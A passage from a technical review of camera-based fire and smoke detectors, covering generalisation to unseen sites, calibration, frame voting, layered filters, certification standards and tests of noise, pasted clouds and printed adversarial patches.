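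### Colour and heat at unseen sites

The FLAME 3 test separates training and test images by location. Hopkins and colleagues flew drones with colour and thermal cameras over prescribed burns, fires that land managers light on purpose. They trained a small network on images from three burns in Arizona and Florida, or on the older FLAME collections, and tested it on 430 images from two burns in Oregon, half of which showed fire. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

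| Training images | Fires found (of 215) | False alarms (of 215) | Accuracy | How often a fire image outscored a harmless one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME 2, colour | 16 | 35 | 45.58% | 43% |
| FLAME 3, colour | 207 | 179 | 56.51% | 72% |
| FLAME 2 and 3, colour | 31 | 18 | 53.02% | 69% |
| FLAME 2, thermal pictures | 184 | 113 | 66.51% | 73% |
| FLAME 3, thermal pictures | 215 | 9 | 97.91% | 100% |
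| FLAME 3, temperatures | 215 | 7 | 98.37% | 100% |

Because the set is balanced, a model that gave every image the same label would score 50%. The FLAME 2 colour model came close to this, labelling 379 of the 430 images as harmless. The FLAME 3 colour model made the opposite error. Hopkins and colleagues praise its recall of 96%, but it labelled 83% of the harmless images as fire, which would make it useless as an alarm.

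The gap between 45.58% and 98.37% accuracy reflects two changes, newer training data and a thermal camera instead of a colour one. The newer data raised accuracy by 11 points with colour images and by 31 points with thermal images. Switching from colour to thermal images within FLAME 3 added 41 points, so the type of camera mattered more than the breadth of the data.

The best thermal results are probably somewhat too high. Hopkins and colleagues used temperature to help label the images. They generally labelled an image as harmless if no point was above about 80°C and as fire if any point was above about 200°C. People reviewed or excluded the rest. A network that receives temperatures can learn much the same rule. They also report each model's best result on the test set during training, which favours scores that are high by chance.

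Even the model with 98.37% accuracy would need a better threshold in use. It classified 3.3% of harmless images as fire. Its 97% precision depends on the balanced test set and would fall to about 3% if one image in a thousand showed fire. It scored every fire image higher than every harmless one, so a higher threshold could have removed all seven false alarms without missing a fire. But nobody installing a detector at a new site knows that threshold in advance.

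Detectors trained on thermal images do not always work well on thermal images from other collections. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found that detectors trained on some thermal collections scored an mAP below 0.095 on another, even when the required overlap was a lenient 0.25. The targets were small drones, which are far cooler than flames, so a fire detector may well do better. The camera's automatic contrast adjustment also made some detectors lose their targets abruptly, and similar adjustment in a thermal fire camera could cause the same problem.

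### Broader training data

Two newer collections are meant to cover more of the scenes that a detector will meet. *DetectiumFire* (Liu, Khajavi and Jiang, 2025) contains 7,549 real images of fire and about 7,000 without. The fires include types that older collections often lack, such as electrical fires (213 images) and burning gas tanks (159), ships (42) and planes (14). The harmless images include red sunsets, fire-like clouds and bright lamps in the dark. To limit duplicates, the team took only one or two frames from each stage of a fire. A neural network that compares images flagged 23% of the fire images as duplicates, against 55% in D-Fire.

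They trained the same object detector on each collection and tested it on both:

| Training collection | mAP on DetectiumFire | mAP on D-Fire |
|---|---|---|
| DetectiumFire | 43.7% | 40.3% |
| D-Fire | 24.9% | 40.3% |

On D-Fire, the model trained on DetectiumFire did as well as one trained on D-Fire itself. The team chose test images at random, so D-Fire's many duplicates probably helped the D-Fire model, which makes the result more impressive than it looks. The 19-point gap on DetectiumFire is harder to interpret. Candle and lighter flames make up 28% of its fire images, and a detector may miss them because its training images showed mostly dangerous fires. An alarm should often ignore a candle anyway. The categories are also small, and 14 burning planes are too few to represent every airport.

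Hamdan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection*, instead labelled lookalikes as a class of their own in GWFP, the Global Wildfire Prevention Dataset. It has 6,200 images of fog and "waterdogs", natural formations shaped like smoke. The main training set has 26,000 smoke images and 27,200 harmless ones, but only 618 of flames. The team split the source images and videos before cutting them into squares, so overlapping squares could not end up on both sides of the split.

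They then tested several networks on another collection, FlameVision. ResNet-50 fell from 94.7% to 89.7% accuracy, and a version with an added mathematical transform that mixes information from across the image fell from 95.2% to 91.9%. These drops are much smaller than most of those that Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues found. The F1 scores are less reassuring, as Swin Transformer, another common network, kept 82.1% accuracy but fell to an F1 of 61.2%. Those two figures don't fit the paper's counts of smoke and harmless images in FlameVision, which would imply an F1 of at least 82% at that accuracy, so the comparison is only approximate.

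In a separate test on fog and waterdogs, a system that also used motion had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a detection rate of 78%. Hamdan and colleagues did not train a model without the lookalikes, so the paper can't show how much they helped. The low false-alarm rate may come mainly from using motion.

Developers can also adapt a model to a new type of scene without labelling any images from it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Fire Detection Across Indoor and Outdoor Scenes*, trained a classifier on labelled images from one setting and unlabelled images from the other. They also trained a second network to predict each image's setting from the classifier's internal signals, and trained the classifier to produce signals that made this prediction harder. Accuracy reached 89.44% when the model was adapted from indoor to outdoor scenes and 79.10% in the other direction. They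 used the target test images to select the best version of each model, so a model chosen before installation might do worse.

Broad training alone does not solve the problem. The general-purpose AI models that Zhao and colleagues tested learned from far more varied pictures than any fire detector. Without a reference frame, they raised false alarms on at most 2.4% of clear frames. But they all missed more than a third of the smoke frames, even though the team had left out the first three minutes after each plume became visible.

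### Calibration

A detector that fails at a new site would be less dangerous if its scores revealed its uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Zhang, Zhou and Gong (2025), in *Learning to Calibrate for Reliable Visual Fire Detection*, write this as

P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*,

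where *Ŷ* is the model's answer, *Y* the correct one and *P̂* the model's confidence. To measure how far a model departs from this, they sort its answers into ranges of confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each range. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each range.

For example, suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 57 right, and gives 40 answers with 90% confidence and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero for the first group and 15 percentage points for the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

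Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for poor calibration during training and tested it on two fire image datasets. On DFAN, which sorts fires into types such as boat, bus and forest fires, the ECE fell from 0.054 to 0.040 and accuracy fell from 87.5% to 86.9%. On EdgeFireSmoke, a set of drone images, the ECE fell from 0.012 to 0.006 and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8%.

The DFAN result comes from about 380 test images, so the improvement could be partly chance. It also provides little evidence about false alarms, because only about ten of those images showed no fire and most of the confidence scores concern which type of object is burning. It is also unclear why the method should improve calibration. Counting right answers gives a value that jumps between 0 and 1, which gradient-based training can't use, so the team replaced it with a smooth curve. As printed, that curve depends only on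 the model's confidence, not on whether the answer was right.

More importantly, both tests used images from the same collection as the training data. Calibration can fail at a new site even if a model still ranks images fairly well. In the FLAME 3 test, adding FLAME 2 to the colour training data barely changed how often a fire image outscored a harmless one (72% before, 69% after), but the number of fires found fell from 207 to 31 because most of the fires now scored below the threshold.

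The rarity of fire causes a further mismatch. Suppose a score of 90% is correctly calibrated on a collection in which half the images show fire. That score is nine times as common among images of fire as among harmless scenes. If only one frame in 10,000 shows fire at the new site, a frame with the same score has about a 0.09% chance of showing fire. Developers can correct for this if they know roughly how rare fires are, but they can't correct in the same way for scenery they have never seen.

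### The reply from supporters of worst-case testing

Researchers who favour worst-case testing accept that detectors fail in new places, but argue that broader data is not enough to solve the problem. A larger collection improves average performance on the scenes it contains, but doesn't limit how badly a detector can perform on others. It can even do harm, as the drop from 207 fires to 31 shows. A detector trained on every type of forest may also be just as easy to fool with a computed pixel change, and none of the cross-collection tests described here checks for that.

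Testing at more sites gives only limited assurance. Suppose a detector works at 20 new sites chosen at random. A detector that fails at 14% of all sites would still work at all 20 about one time in twenty, so the test can't rule out a failure rate that high with confidence. In practice, test sites are seldom chosen at random, because researchers go where land managers permit flights or where cameras already exist.

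People who worry more about unfamiliar scenes can answer that worst-case guarantees have the same gap. Those guarantees cover small pixel changes to images the tester already has, not the difference between an Arizona pine forest and an Oregon meadow. People who hold this view can also accept part of the objection by reporting accuracy at the worst site as well as the average. In Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on FIRE had the best average accuracy, 77%, but its accuracy on FLAME 1 was 46%.

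## The view that the whole alarm system should be judged, not the classifier

Engineers who build and certify fire alarms usually test the complete product, including its camera, software and alarm output, in front of a real fire. They reason that people in a building respond to the alarm, and one misclassified frame may not change whether it sounds. A system that analyses 12 frames a second has 360 chances to detect a fire in its first 30 seconds. If a passing headlight or an attacker spoils some of those frames, the rest may still trigger the alarm, and a heat sensor or a guard may detect the fire even if they don't.

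This view also makes pixel attacks seem less important. Someone who can alter the images on their way to the detector could instead replace them with yesterday's footage of an empty room. A classifier trained to resist altered pixels would still miss a fire hidden this way, but a secure connection would stop both attacks.

Some official guidance treats video as only part of the protection. FIA describes video detectors as one of several means used in a fire alarm system. The American certification body FM Approvals cautions in its *Examination Standard for Video Image Fire Detectors for Automatic Fire Alarm Signaling* (2023) that video detectors are not meant to directly replace standard open-area protection.

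### Voting over frames

The simplest way to use several frames is to let them vote. Suppose a detector gives a wrong answer in a share *p* of frames, and an error in one frame makes an error in the next no more likely. The chance that at least *m* of *n* frames are wrong is

P = Σ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from *m* to *n*.

A detector might wrongly report fire in 1% of harmless frames and miss fire in 20% of frames that show it. If the system raises the alarm only when at least three frames in a group of five report fire, it would raise a false alarm for about 0.001% of harmless groups and miss 5.8% of fire groups. At one frame a second, the detector alone would make 864 false reports a day, while the system would raise a false alarm about once every six days.

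Voting therefore reduces both kinds of error, which changing the threshold can't do. But the calculation assumes independent errors, and neighbouring frames from a fixed camera are almost identical. If half of the misclassified frames come from a lamp that causes errors in all five frames of a group, about 0.5% of harmless groups will set off the alarm. That is 86 false alarms a day, roughly 500 times as many as with independent errors.

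The same limit applies to misses. If dirt on the lens hides one fire in twenty for as long as it burns, no voting rule can bring the miss rate below 5%. A picture of a fire on a wall gets much the same score in every frame, so waiting longer only delays the false alarm. An attacker who controls the video can also alter every frame. Voting works best against errors that come and go, such as sensor noise.

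### Adding a second sensor or a person

A second sensor is more useful than a second frame from the same camera if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each miss 5% of fires and give a false alarm in 1% of harmless periods, independently. If either can raise the alarm, the system misses only 0.25% of fires, but the false-alarm rate nearly doubles, to about 2%. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 0.01%, but misses rise to 9.75%.

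Cameras designed to respond to smoke and flame together involve a similar trade-off. FIA's *Video Fire Detectors and Detection Systems* (2021) explains that such a detector may ignore a fire that produces only one of them, but may also be much less prone to false alarms.

A person or general-purpose AI model that reviews flagged images works like the stricter rule. The reviewer can reject a sunset mistaken for fire but never sees a fire that the detector failed to flag. A second sensor can also be attacked. Researchers have triggered and suppressed alarms in conventional optical beam smoke detectors.

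### What each filter contributes

*A Multi-Stage Computer Vision Framework for Real-Time Fire Detection* (2026) measures how much a series of filters improves one detector. The system, NexFire Pro, runs a small object detector called YOLOv8n on up to sixteen camera streams. Its design addresses four kinds of failure:

- **Changing light.** Before detection, software raises the contrast of dark and near-infrared images, which lack most of a flame's usual colour.
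- **Still objects that resemble fire,** such as indicator lamps. A motion check discards a box if too few of the pixels inside it have changed.
- **Heat sources that belong in the scene,** such as a furnace. The operator draws exclusion zones, and the system discards any box whose centre lies inside one.
- **Brief errors.** The system raises an alarm only if detections continue for two seconds, or 1.2 seconds at night.

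The eight test cameras contributed no training images, which avoids the near-duplicate frames that inflate many published scores. They covered places such as a furnace hall, a warehouse corridor and an outdoor storage yard, and two were recorded videos. The experiment started with the detector alone and added one filter at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Version tested | False alarms, as a share of all alarms | Fire and smoke missed |
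|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 18.3% | 17.9% |
| Motion check added | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Exclusion zones added | 6.5% | 18.8% |
| Night correction added | 6.3% | 15.1% |
| Two-second rule added | 6.1% | 14.3% |

For every 100 real alarms, the detector alone raised about 22 false ones. The motion check cut this to about 9, and the full system cut it to between 6 and 7. The motion check raised the miss rate by 0.7 percentage points, and the exclusion zones raised it by another 0.2. Results varied by about half a point between runs, so the 0.2-point increase could be due to chance.

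Night correction did little to reduce false alarms overall but reduced misses by 3.7 points. Its effect was much larger on a separate set of 1,247 near-infrared frames, where misses fell from 38.7% to 20.3% and precision rose from 64.1% to 83.9%.

The last row is odd, because a rule that only rejects short detections can't find more fires. The 0.8-point improvement may come from the system keeping a confirmed alarm active through a missed frame, or from variation between runs.

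These filters add far fewer misses than the ones Dumitru and Spînu tested, which rejected many real fires, largely because of a colour check on single images. NexFire Pro has no colour check, and its motion check can use video instead of single images. Because the number of added misses varies between filters, a developer has to measure it for each one.

The order in which the filters were added also affects how much credit each one gets. A still lamp inside an exclusion zone counts as a success for the motion check because that filter was added first. The paper states that removing any one filter would worsen the false-alarm figure by at least 0.2 points, but the published experiment only added filters. Testing this would require removing each filter from the complete system in turn. The last two filters each improved the figure by 0.2 points, while a modest change to the motion threshold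 moved it by up to 1.5 points.

The small loss in detection from the exclusion zones may not carry over to other sites either, because it depends on how many of the test fires were inside a zone. The labels also add uncertainty. When a second person relabelled 80 of the images, the two sets of boxes had an F1 agreement of only 0.51, mostly because the two people marked different faint regions.

Frame-by-frame results show why the system needs some rule about time. It wrongly reported fire or smoke in 103 of 94,920 harmless frames, or 0.11%. At 12 frames a second, that rate would give more than 1,100 false reports per camera per day. The system also missed 9% of the frames that showed fire or smoke.

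The same rule can behave differently on a slower computer. The system allows a gap of half a second between detections. At 12 frames a second, that is about six missed frames in a row. Without a graphics processor, the system analyses only three or four frames a second, so one missed frame can exceed the limit. If exceeding it restarts the two-second count, and each frame has an independent 9% chance of being missed, a two-second stretch at three frames a second would be unbroken only about half the time. The alarm would often come late even though the classifier was identical. Testing the classifier alone can't reveal this delay, which is a good argument for testing the complete system.

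### Motion, flicker and heat

NexFire Pro's motion check compares each frame with a model of the background built from about 500 earlier frames, or roughly 40 seconds of video at 12 frames a second. A steady lamp becomes part of the background, and a framed picture of a fire should too. A film of a fire could pass the check because the image keeps moving. A real hazard that glows without moving might be rejected.

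Normally at least 15% of the pixels in a box must have changed. The system lowers this threshold for smoke, night images and the upper part of the picture, where thin smoke gathers. All three reductions together bring it down to 1.2%. This helps the system avoid discarding faint smoke but makes the check very weak in those conditions.

A flicker check looks for the rhythm of a flame. Measuring flicker takes at least two frames per cycle, so a system that analyses 12 frames a second can measure up to six cycles a second. With sixteen cameras, NexFire Pro analyses five or six frames a second and could measure no more than three cycles. A forest camera that takes one frame a minute is too slow for a flicker check.

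Commercial products differ in how they use flicker. *The development of test methods to assess video flame and video smoke detectors* (Chagger, 2019) describes experiments at BRE, a British building research organisation. In the usual bench test for flame detectors, a methane flame burns behind an opening while a device called a chopper interrupts the light to make it flicker. Neither of two video flame detectors raised an alarm in this test. One responded after the chopper was switched off, leaving a steady flame. The other apparently needed the flame's edges in view.

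That second detector responded to a Bunsen burner, but the burner's flame was too erratic for a repeatable test. The researchers filmed it and repeated a 0.76-second segment to make a video of about 20 seconds. Although the detector analysed moving images, all eight cameras of that type raised an alarm when the researchers played the video on a laptop, at distances between 2.2 and 2.55 metres. They had turned off the delay that normally precedes an alarm, but the video ran in a loop, so a short delay might not have prevented one.

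Heat provides a more independent check. A painting is about as warm as the wall behind it, and a screen is far cooler than a flame, so a camera that measures temperature should be able to reject both. *Early Wildfire Detection and Identification* explains that long-wave infrared cameras also detect fires through smoke and in poor light. But many earlier systems converted the camera's readings to 8-bit images, which have 256 levels instead of the sensor's 16,384 to 65,536. If the conversion stretches the contrast in each frame, a warm radiator could look as bright as a flame.

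Near-infrared cameras, which many sites use at night, record light just beyond the visible range rather than temperature. Much of that light is reflected, and bright lamps can still resemble fire. *Detection Fire in Camera RGB-NIR* (2025) reports that detectors still mistake streetlights for flames and proposes a second classifier to check each detection. Its results cover only the first detector, so they don't show how many false alarms the second classifier would remove.

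### The BRE fire tests

BRE also tested video flame detectors outdoors on 21 fires of heptane or methylated spirits, at distances of up to 100 metres. The detectors responded similarly to the yellow, sooty flames of heptane and the pale flames of methylated spirits, though Chagger gives results for only one of the two detector products because the data for the other were lost. Response times grew longer and much more variable with distance, and gusts of wind may have added to the variation.

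To test smoke detection, the researchers burned wood, cotton, plastic and liquid fuel in a dimly lit hangar, 35 metres from the cameras. Detectors from three manufacturers responded 92%, 62% and 21% of the time over 15 fires. Background colour mattered much less than the manufacturer. Detection averaged 58% to 59% when smoke and background contrasted, 55% for black smoke on black and 50% for white smoke on white. The last figure is surprisingly high, because FIA describes white smoke against a white background as almost impossible to detect. The smoke's shadow on the screen may have made it easier to detect.

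Chagger concluded that testing every combination of smoke and background would add cost without much benefit, and instead proposed a limited set of laboratory fires, followed by tests at each site with the kinds of smoke expected there. The small average effect of background colour supports this, but an average over three products can hide one that fails badly against a particular background.

### What product standards test

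Three standards now set out how to test a complete video detector. FM Approvals' standard, FM 3232, covers combined smoke and flame detectors. Its smoke tests use paper, wood, flammable liquid and smouldering material. Its flame tests use trays of heptane and alcohol, a metre-long methane flame, and two cardboard boxes filled with crumpled paper. The manufacturer states the distances at which the detector works, and the detector must raise an alarm within 30 seconds.

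Section 4.4 of FM 3232 requires testing detectors with false stimuli, which are harmless sources that might look like fire: direct and reflected sunlight (only for outdoor detectors), arc welding, a 1,500-watt electric heater, and incandescent, fluorescent and halogen lamps. The tester uses both steady sources and modulated ones, whose light varies as a flame's does. The detector must not raise an alarm at the false source, and must then detect a real test fire while that source is still in view. The second requirement prevents a manufacturer from passing by making the detector ignore any scene with a bright lamp.

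FM 3232 also requires one detector to run for 30 days without a false signal, at its highest sensitivity and in a place with clean air, such as an office. If false alarms occur at random, a detector that averages one every ten days still has about a 5% chance of passing.

BRE Global's *Loss Prevention Standard LPS 1976* (2024) covers video flame detectors and, unlike FM 3232, is meant for products that serve as a building's primary fire detection. It tests four detectors against each of two fires. One fire burns heptane with a yellow flame, and the other burns methylated spirits, in a tray with more than twice the area, to represent a "clear (invisible)" flame. The two least sensitive detectors are placed at the greatest distance the manufacturer claims and the two most sensitive at the shortest. All four must respond within 30 seconds.

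LPS 1976 tests for false alarms with a 300-watt infrared lamp half a metre from a shielded gas flame. The detector must ignore the lamp for five minutes, then respond to the flame with the lamp still on. Outdoor detectors must also ignore a floodlight reflected from a vibrating tray of water, which produces three patterns of moving light. In another test, the detector must respond to a flame in front of a brightly lit white screen.

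LPS 1976 applies only to flames from carbon-based materials. Hydrogen contains no carbon, so approval under this standard would not show that a detector can protect a hydrogen plant. Most of the other tests use a gas burner with its air slots closed to make the flame visible, so they don't cover the blue flame of a well-aired burner.

The international standard ISO 7240-29:2024, ISO's *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2024), covers only detectors that use visible light to detect smoke and flame in and around buildings. A proof of the standard, ISO's *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2023), requires false-alarm tests with fluorescent, metal halide and halogen lamps and an LED beacon. Tests with seven other light sources and arc welding are optional, and apply only if the manufacturer claims that the detector is immune to them. The test fires include methylated spirits.

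ISO 7240-29 has the most detailed tests of the lens. A detector must signal a fault if dirt or a change of focus stops it from detecting a fire, or if something covers the lens completely. The standard includes a method for simulating dirt particles. According to FIA, testers using the 2017 version dirtied the lens until just before the detector signalled a fault, then checked that the detector's sensitivity had changed by a factor of less than 1.6. This matters because dirt can delay an alarm before there is enough of it to trigger a warning.

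| | FM 3232 | LPS 1976 | ISO 7240-29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale or blue flames | Alcohol fire | Methylated-spirit fire | Methylated-spirit fire |
| Dirt on the lens | Fault signal for loss of contrast or clarity | Optional fault test | Fault test with simulated dirt |
| Part of the fire hidden from view | No test | No test | No test listed |
| Paintings, photographs or films of fire | No test | No test | No test listed |
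| Digitally altered images | No test | No test | No test listed |

The optional lens test in LPS 1976 may block the window completely, so passing it doesn't show that the detector can recognise a partly dirty window. All three standards restrict who can change a detector's settings, and FM 3232 also requires a warning if the video link fails. These measures make tampering harder, but they don't test how the detector responds to altered images.

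The lack of a test for films of fire is notable because test laboratories use such films. BRE played recorded smoke to video smoke detectors to compare their sensitivity, and FIA explains that the 2017 version of the ISO standard allowed a recorded fire on a large screen for the same purpose. A detector that rejected every film of a fire would therefore be harder to certify by this method.

### Fixed tests and learned models

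The main objection to these standards is that a fixed list of physical tests can't show how a learned model will respond to anything not on the list. Lists suit conventional flame detectors better because those devices measure radiation at a few wavelengths, so an engineer who knows how one responds to a halogen lamp can predict its response to similar lamps. A neural network may raise no alarm for the lamp but raise one for a neon sign or an orange jacket, for reasons its developers don't know.

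BRE's own experiments support this objection. Its researchers couldn't find one bench test that suited both flame detectors, because the products recognised flames in different ways. FIA adds that manufacturers usually keep their algorithms confidential, so a laboratory can't choose test scenes to suit a particular model's likely weaknesses. But developers can read the standards and add pictures of the listed lamps to their training data. A model could then pass because it had learned those lamps, even if it couldn't handle others.

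Software updates cause a similar problem, because retraining can change a model's behaviour in scenes unrelated to the reason for the update. Extra training images can also make it miss more fires, as they did in the FLAME 3 test. FM 3232 requires a new version number for changed software and approval for changes to critical documents, but it doesn't list the tests that a retrained model must repeat.

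People who favour testing the whole system can answer that image collections also miss faults, such as a slow computer, a badly focused lens or an alarm signal that never reaches the panel. They also accept that laboratory approval is not enough, which is why Chagger proposed further tests on site. FIA goes further and calls the environment an integral part of the detector. If so, a laboratory pass is weak evidence of how a detector will work in any particular building, and the tests on site have to provide most of the assurance.

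System tests would also be more informative if testers recorded the result for every frame, because a system can pass even if its classifier is weak. Under the three-of-five rule, a classifier that misses 20% of frames still detects fire in 94% of five-frame groups, and one that misses 1% detects it in nearly all of them. Both would probably pass a test with a few fires. If dirt or haze then made each classifier miss another 30% of frames, the weaker one would detect fire in only 50% of groups and the stronger one in about 82%.

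## Whether noise, dirt, occlusion and patches defeat detectors in the field

Researchers left a fire classifier doing little better than guessing by computing attacks on stored images and feeding them straight to the network. People who favour worst-case testing can cite this result, but sceptics doubt that such attacks would work in the field, where a lens, distance, weather and compression may come between the attacker and the network. A dirty lens or a tree in front of the fire spoils the image without an attacker, so this doubt does not apply to ordinary damage.

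The obstacles an attacker faces depend on where they alter the image. Someone who can edit images after they leave the camera avoids the effects of the lens and the weather, but JPEG compression may still remove the changes. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 numbers that describe coarse and fine patterns, and rounds each number to a multiple of a fixed step. In the standard table for brightness at medium quality, the steps range from 10 to 121. Moving every pixel up or down by one level typically changes each of the 64 numbers by about 1, so most of them round to the same value as before. Larger changes, such as the 4 to 16 levels that Kose and Zhou used, survive more often, and an attacker who alters the image after compression avoids the problem.

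An attacker who can reach only the scene or the lens needs a physical object, such as a printed patch or a sticker. None of the main experiments with such objects used a fire detector, so the evidence on fire detectors comes mostly from tests of ordinary damage.

### Noise added to smoke images

The most detailed of these tests is WARP, the Wildfire Adversarial Robustness Procedure, which Ide and Yang published in a journal in January 2025. They trained two object detectors on 2,704 images, about 90% of which showed smoke, often cropped and enlarged. One detector, YOLOv8n, is a convolutional network, which analyses an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas. The other, RT-DETR-l, is a transformer, which can relate any part of an image to any other. It has 33 million adjustable parameters, about ten times as many as YOLOv8n.

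The 1,661 test images were unedited frames from a Californian network of wildfire cameras, and all contained smoke. Even without added damage, YOLOv8n missed the smoke in 165 of them (10%) and RT-DETR-l missed it in 559 (34%).

For the noise test, Ide and Yang altered each image *x* according to the formula

*x*′ = (1 − *a*)*x* + *aσr*.

The noise level *a* runs from 0 to 1, *σ* is the standard deviation of the image's pixel values, and *r* is random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They raised *a* from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.001 and measured how much of its original mAP each detector lost, using the stricter version of mAP.

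| Noise level *a* | mAP lost by YOLOv8n | mAP lost by RT-DETR-l |
|---|---|---|
| 0.210 | 50.8% | 86.5% |
| 0.400 | 89.5% | 99.2% |

The gap between the detectors was widest at 0.210, so that row shows the comparison at its most extreme.

The formula also dims the image, because it multiplies every pixel value by 1 − *a*. If a plume has a brightness of 140 on a scale of 255 and the hillside behind it 120, then at *a* = 0.210 they fall to about 111 and 95, and the difference between them shrinks from 20 levels to 16. If the image has a standard deviation of 50, the noise added to each pixel has a standard deviation of 10.5 levels. The results therefore mix the effects of noise and lost contrast. Running the test once with only the dimming and once with only the noise would separate them.

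Evidence from another task suggests that noise caused most of the drop in performance. *COD10K-C* (2026) tests models that outline camouflaged objects, which, like faint smoke, barely stand out from the background. Noise and blur reduced these models' performance the most, while changes that mainly affected brightness and contrast had little effect.

The smoke was still present in WARP's noisy images. In the example, averaging the brightness over a plume 30 pixels square would reduce the noise to about a third of a brightness level, far less than the remaining difference of 16 levels. Ide and Yang say noise of this strength is barely visible and looks like a slight dimming. The detectors failed on images in which a person could probably still see the smoke. An attacker allowed changes of the same size could do at least as much harm, because random noise isn't the worst case.

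It is less clear how many alarms would fail, because mAP also falls when a detector still finds the fire but places the box less accurately. In one pair of examples at *a* = 0.210, YOLOv8n's confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.62 and RT-DETR-l's from 0.82 to 0.38. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, only RT-DETR-l would have missed the fire, and at 0.25 neither would have.

The detectors also failed in different ways. YOLOv8n tended to report only clearly white smoke, which would delay the alarm. RT-DETR-l began to label the sky as smoke, once with a confidence of 0.59. Since every test image contained smoke, the experiment can't measure how often noise would cause false alarms in scenes without smoke.

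Ide and Yang's study also can't show that transformers are generally more fragile, because it compared only one model of each type, and the two differed in size and initial performance. Ide and Yang suggest that RT-DETR-l did worse because it had too few training images, since other researchers have found transformers to be the more robust type when trained on more data.

Ide and Yang present the noise as a stand-in for poor network connections and debris on the lens, but it only loosely resembles the effects of either. Lost data tends to produce frozen frames or blocks of wrong colour, and a raindrop blurs one part of the view. The noise is more like what a camera produces at night, when the light is weak and the sensor's own noise becomes prominent.

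### Clouds pasted into smoke images

In WARP's second test, Ide and Yang divided each test image into a grid of 25 by 25 cells and pasted a picture of a white cloud, 25 pixels square, into one cell at a time. This produced 625 altered versions of each image and more than a million for each detector. At an input size of 640 pixels, the cloud covers about 0.15% of the image.

They counted an image as detected if the model drew at least one box anywhere in it, and defined two measures for each image *i*:

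- *α*ᵢ = the share of the 625 positions at which the cloud turned a detected image into a missed one.
- *β*ᵢ = the share of the 625 positions at which the cloud turned a missed image into a detected one.

They averaged each measure over all 1,661 images. A third measure counted boxes that overlapped the cloud itself by at least 0.5.

| | YOLOv8n | RT-DETR-l |
|---|---|---|
| Images detected without the cloud | 1,496 | 1,102 |
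| Images missed without the cloud | 165 | 559 |
| Average *α* (detections lost) | 0.00000867 | 0 |
| Average *β* (detections gained) | 0.495 | 0.337 |
| Highest average *β* the formula allows | 0.099 | 0.337 |
| Boxes on the cloud | 32 | 98 |

By these definitions, the cloud almost never hid smoke that a detector had found. YOLOv8n lost a detection in about 9 of its million trials, and RT-DETR-l lost none. The cloud often led a detector to find smoke it had otherwise missed.

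The paper's text describes the reverse. It states that one small cloud easily flips a prediction of smoke, with probabilities of about 50% and 34%, and that both models are robust when they predict no smoke. Its evidence for that robustness is that RT-DETR-l never changed from smoke to no smoke, but this means that smoke the model had detected stayed detected. The journal version has the same definitions, numbers and contradiction.

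The *β* values themselves are also a problem. An image that the model detects without the cloud has a *β* of zero, so the average over all images can't exceed the share that the model missed. For YOLOv8n that limit is 165/1,661, or 0.099, but the table gives 0.495. For RT-DETR-l the reported value equals the limit, which would require the cloud to produce a detection at every position in all 559 missed images. That value may be the model's ordinary miss rate, entered in the wrong column.

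Ide and Yang may have averaged *β* over only the missed images. YOLOv8n would then have gained about 51,000 detections, although it drew only 32 boxes that matched the cloud. The other detections would have to be elsewhere in the image, perhaps on the real smoke. Pasting the cloud may have involved resizing or re-saving the image, which could push borderline scores over the threshold. Repeating the procedure with a fully transparent cloud would test this.

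Swapping *α* and *β* in the table would make the text correct and bring every value within its limit. But it would also mean that a cloud covering 0.15% of the image hides smoke from YOLOv8n at half of all positions, most of them far from the smoke, and that the remark about RT-DETR-l is false. The definitions are more believable. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that a small cloud seldom hides smoke from these detectors, but the values of *β* are too doubtful to use.

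The models boxed the cloud in fewer than one trial in 10,000, and this count doesn't depend on *α* or *β*. It contradicts the abstract, which states that both models generally struggled to tell the clouds from smoke. When they did box the cloud, it was usually close to real smoke. Between 81% and 88% of these errors occurred in a middle strip covering a fifth of the image, where most of the smoke also was. Ide and Yang suspect that the models had learned to associate that strip with smoke, but the nearby smoke could explain the pattern equally well.

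Clouds can still cause false alarms. The cloud in this test was small and always the same, and the test couldn't measure false alarms because it included no smoke-free images. *Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery* (2026) found that its model consistently labelled thick cloud as heavy smoke. The model's estimate of its own uncertainty rose when the researchers blurred the images, but not when it mistook cloud for smoke. An operator could use such an estimate to notice an out-of-focus lens, but not to reject clouds.

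Ide and Yang propose four changes to training: adding noise with *a* between 0.1 and 0.4, pasting in clouds, combining several images into collages, and cutting images into quarters so the smoke appears larger. They say in the abstract that these changes improve precision and robustness, but they leave the analysis to future studies, so it is unknown whether the changes help.

### Printed patches and lens stickers

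Experiments with other kinds of detector show how well a designed pattern survives outside the computer. To prepare a pattern for varied conditions, an attacker searches for the one that does the most damage on average:

max over *δ* of the average of J(*h*(A(*δ*, *x*, *t*)), *y*).

Here *δ* is the pattern, *x* an image with the correct label *y*, and *t* a change such as rotation. The function A applies that change to the pattern and inserts the result into the image, and J measures the error of the model *h*. The average is taken over many images and changes. A pattern found this way should work under the conditions included in the search, but it may fail under conditions the attacker left out or simulated badly.

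Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested two such patterns on detectors of everyday objects. They printed the patches on ordinary paper and placed them in a room with a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects. One patch could suppress detections from a distance, but it stopped working about 400 pixels from an object. It still worked when turned up to 40° around two axes, but only up to 20° around the third. It also failed when bright light overexposed the image, although brightening a digital copy of the scene made no difference.

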